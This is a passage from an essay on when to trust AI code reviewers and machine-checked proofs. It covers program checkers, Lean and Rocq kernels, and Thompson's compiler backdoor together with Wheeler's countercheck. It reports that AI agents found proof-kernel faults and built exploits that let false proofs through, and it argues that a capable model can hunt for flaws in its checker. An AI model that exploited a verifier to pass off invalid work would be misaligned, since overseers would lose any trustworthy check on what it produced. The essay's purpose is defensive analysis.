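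Real reviewers also tend to approve too much. At the rates Shen and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, an alarm would raise a 5% probability of harm to 33%, and a clearance would lower it only to about 2.5%.

An alarm can also come with evidence that anyone can test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a trial on 21 known bugs, in which Anthropic counted a bug as found only if the model supplied an input that made the faulty and the repaired program behave differently. A developer can run such an input to confirm the bug without trusting the model. No similar input can show that a program is free of bugs. When Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the source code, it found 11 of the 21 bugs in three attempts at each, and the later Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5.2 found only five of the nine bugs that no model seemed to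 have memorized in training, so its failure to find a bug is weak evidence that a program has none.

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software uses the model's output as alarms. Outside security firms triage and validate the findings, and people review them before they go to the software's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects this way by 2 November. In an earlier count, Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious, and that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. With these figures, nobody has to treat the model as an unverified source of alarms, although the figures don't show how many flaws it missed.

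### Believing a claim and accepting it

Philosophers distinguish accepting a claim from believing it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and *acceptance* as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels that it is true. A defence lawyer who privately doubts her client's innocence can still accept it while she prepares the case. People can choose what they accept, but mostly not what they believe.

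Michael Bratman added in the same year that acceptance can vary with the task while belief stays the same. Someone budgeting for building work may assume every cost will be at the top of the builder's estimate. She would assume something different if she were betting on the final bill.

When the team must treat every flagged patch as harmful until somebody inspects it, the developer accepts the claim "this patch is harmful". She uses it as a premise when deciding what to release, although she thinks it is probably false. Trusting, in Barnett's sense, requires belief, so neither ban forbids this kind of acceptance. This conclusion is an inference, because Barnett did not write the definition with acceptance in mind.

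The distinction between accepting a claim and believing it is easy to abuse. A developer who accepts every clearance and ships the code behaves just like one who believes every clearance, and having an open mind doesn't excuse her. Accepting a clearance has to be justified by weighing the harm a mistake could do against the effort of checking, and for the payment system it isn't. She also has to keep claims she has only accepted out of the reviewer's record. If the team scores the reviewer as correct whenever it treated a cleared patch as sound, it is using the reviewer's own reports to judge the reviewer's accuracy.

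### One reason among others

Some AI systems have a record of outperforming the people who use them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether users should replace their own reasons with such a system's verdict or add the verdict to them. He calls the first option AI Preemptionism and adapts it from Linda Zagzebski's account of human authorities.

One reason to replace your own judgment with a source's is its track record. If the source is right more often than you are, mixing your judgment into its verdicts risks making the result less accurate. Replacement also suits people who have no view of their own or whose reasons conflict.

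Lange thinks the standard objections to this view are even stronger for AI. An authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and an AI system's impressive success rate can lead her to assume that the system has taken it into account. She may also find it hard to notice when the system is misleading her, because it gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that expose a human expert. And if the system gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for it has no other reasoning to replace it.

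Lange treats the output of a proven system as a contributory reason, which the user weighs together with the rest of her evidence. She should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated field, if the system shows bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence that the system probably didn't take into account. Otherwise she defers. So in an ordinary case, Lange's user and the preemptionist's both defer, though they watch for different things.

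A developer who keeps her own view of each patch can use her disagreements with a system to find its mistakes. Suppose her judgments are right 80% of the time, a proven system's are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 patches, they would be expected to disagree on 23, and the system would be right on 19 of those. If she overruled it every time, she would do worse than if she accepted its judgments, as the preemptionist warns. But those 23 patches include 4 of the system's 5 mistakes. If she inspected all 23 and judged each correctly, she would be right on 99 of the 100 patches, and she could not have known which ones to inspect if she had given up her own view.

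The argument from track records doesn't apply to a source that has no track record. If the developer replaced her own judgments with the unchecked reviewer's, she should expect her accuracy to fall from 80% to 72.5%. Lange himself thinks few current systems meet the conditions for deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

### Answers that anyone can check

Weighing a verdict takes some estimate of how reliable its source is. Sometimes a user can avoid the question by checking the output itself.

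Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that when one agent passes an approval to the next, everyone further along the chain has to trust every agent that relayed it, but any of them can examine a reason. If an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one, a reader can only take its word unless it adds a reason she can check, such as that the older version still used a web address that no longer exists. Explanations that offer nothing to check may do harm. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

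For some problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers by the school method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether *A* times *B* equals *C*. The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the test misses the error at most half the time, so 20 repetitions would all miss it less than once in a million.

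Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built a general theory around such tests in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their *program checker* examines a program's answer to one question. It must almost certainly pass a program that is correct on all inputs, and almost certainly report a bug if the answer to this question is wrong. The checker must also run faster than any program that solves the problem, so a second copy of the suspect program cannot serve as its checker.

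One of their examples checks a suspect program's answer by asking the program more questions. Two networks count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program reports that networks *G* and *H* are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result is the same as *G*. If the networks are different, a correct program will answer yes whenever the checker picked *G* and no whenever it picked *H*. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer has only a 50% chance of matching the pick. A program that wrongly reported a difference would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

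Like Roxanne, this checker has no other source to consult. It avoids her mistake because it already has the answers that a program would give if it were right about the networks, and a program that was wrong could only guess them. No comparable test exists for whether a patch does what a customer wanted.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof is another output that a user can check without trusting its producer. Each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed logical rules, and a program can confirm that it does. Checking a proof therefore takes no ingenuity, even though finding it may take a great deal. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model proposes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

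Users still have to trust the checker, so its designers try to keep the part that must be trusted small. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two ways to do this. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the system stores the whole low-level proof so that anyone can check it with a small program of their own. A sceptic then needs to trust only that program and the logic. The LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised when computers had too little memory to store long proofs, lets only a small core of the software, the *kernel*, create theorems. The rest of the software can be full of errors, but it can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel to apply a rule. But a sceptic has to trust that kernel, since the system leaves no record for anyone else to check.

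Mathematicians now depend on such checkers for results that no person could read through. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it the next day. The check is independent of Claude because Lean's kernel applies fixed rules and shares nothing with Claude's way of producing text. People have also written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

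Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers' account, reports that it exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the fault an hour after receiving a report that isolated it. Lean (2026) warned that the fault could have let through a false proof of any theorem. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this fault and an unrelated one in nanoda.

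In August, Lean's release notes (2026) described another fault, in which the kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof. The notes also credited OpenAI's internal models with finding a separate kernel fault, which an OpenAI agent then used to build two working exploits. Kleppmann's earlier view that it is virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker is still fair for accidental errors, but not for a capable model that searches for faults in the checker. The fixes came before the Riemann proof, which independent checkers also accepted.

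### What users of a proof still have to trust

Programmers can use the same method to prove things about software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the details. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement that the program would exit normally on *every* input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, verified them.

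The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. It also describes one of the discovered bugs, an image decoder flaw that took almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to find it.

A developer who uses one of these libraries needs no opinion about Claude's reliability. She still relies on several other things:

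- **The checker.** A fault in Rocq's kernel could let a false proof through, as faults in Lean's have done.
- **The machine that runs the checker.** One of the faults that Lean fixed in August lay in the software that manages the kernel's memory, and could have led to a false proof on a computer with at least 18 GB free. Others were in an arithmetic library. A defective processor could cause similar trouble.
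- **The model of the world.** The proofs describe single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. They guarantee nothing about a processor or an operating system that behaves differently.
- **The statement.** A program can satisfy a formal statement and still not do what anyone wanted.

The last item is the hardest to deal with. Suppose a model proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement. Likewise, the model that misread the shop's rule about free delivery could give a valid proof that its code charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50.

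Paulson warns that if the definitions or the theorem are wrong, "the proofs mean nothing". He thinks this matters more for software than for mathematics, where the statements usually come ready-made. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library checked that the code stated the right hypothesis before they endorsed the Riemann proof. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that for most software, somebody first has to write down how it should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong.

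The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people can realistically check it. "This program never crashes" is about as simple as such statements get, and here it came from existing tests. If the developer also lets the model write the statement and doesn't read it, she is trusting the model again.

A proof can also identify the source of a report. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that a company hosting a model could otherwise substitute a cheaper one without the customer noticing. The proof doesn't show that the reply is true, but it would let a developer who had measured a model's accuracy as a reviewer confirm that the same model was still answering. The developer would still need to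 check exactly what was proved, because the team does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all describe the same system.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the best-known warning about unchecked software in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". It concerns a compiler, which translates source code that people can read into machine code that a computer can run. Anyone who runs the result takes it to be a faithful translation. Thompson explained how to build a compiler that betrays this assumption and leaves no trace in any source code:

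1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Add a second change so that, whenever the compiler translates its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. Compile this source, install the result as the official compiler, and delete both changes from the source.

Someone who reads the source of the compiler and the login program will find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the installed compiler puts both changes back. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

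Proving that the compiled login program never crashes would not expose the trick, since a program can accept an extra password without crashing. The statement being proved would have to rule out the extra password.

In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), David A. Wheeler described a check that uses a second compiler. The user first confirms that the suspect compiler reproduces itself exactly when it compiles its own source. She then compiles the same source with an unrelated compiler, which gives her a new version of the suspect compiler. Its machine code will differ from the original's because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. She uses this new version to compile the source again and compares the result with the suspect compiler byte for byte.

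If the suspect compiler is faithful to its source, the two files will be identical. If it contains Thompson's changes, they will differ, because the changes were never in the source and the second compiler presumably didn't add them. A match means that the source accurately shows what the compiler does, though the source itself could still contain something harmful.

The second compiler can be slow and bad at most things, as long as it translates this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden changes. An ordinary bug in it would most likely cause a mismatch, which somebody will investigate. Only matching sabotage would let a compromised compiler pass the check.

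The case bears on both bans, though neither Thompson nor Wheeler was writing about credulism. The narrow ban would not have protected anyone, because it only forbids the user to trust the compiler's translation of itself, and the secret password is in the login program, a different piece of software.

The broad ban does no better if a good record is enough to satisfy it. Most programmers have excellent evidence that their compiler works, because it has translated thousands of programs without trouble. Thompson's compiler would have had the same record, since it misbehaves on only two programs. His conclusion, taken literally, is stricter than the broad ban. It rules out trusting even well-tested code that other people wrote, so hardly anyone could follow it and still use a computer.

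Wheeler's check requires less, since the user needs only some reason to think that the second compiler does not contain the same changes, such as evidence that unrelated people wrote it before the suspect compiler existed. An incredulist will point out that this reason is prior evidence about an external source. A credulist can answer that the user was entitled to trust her compiler until Thompson gave her a reason for doubt, and that the check removed that reason. Both would tell her to run the check, so the case supports independent checks without showing that the broad ban is correct.

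A developer cannot get the same assurance from a second AI model's review of a patch as from Wheeler's comparison. That comparison works because a faithful compiler has only one correct output, and because two unrelated compilers are unlikely to contain the same sabotage. Two language models can approve the same faulty patch because they make the same mistakes.
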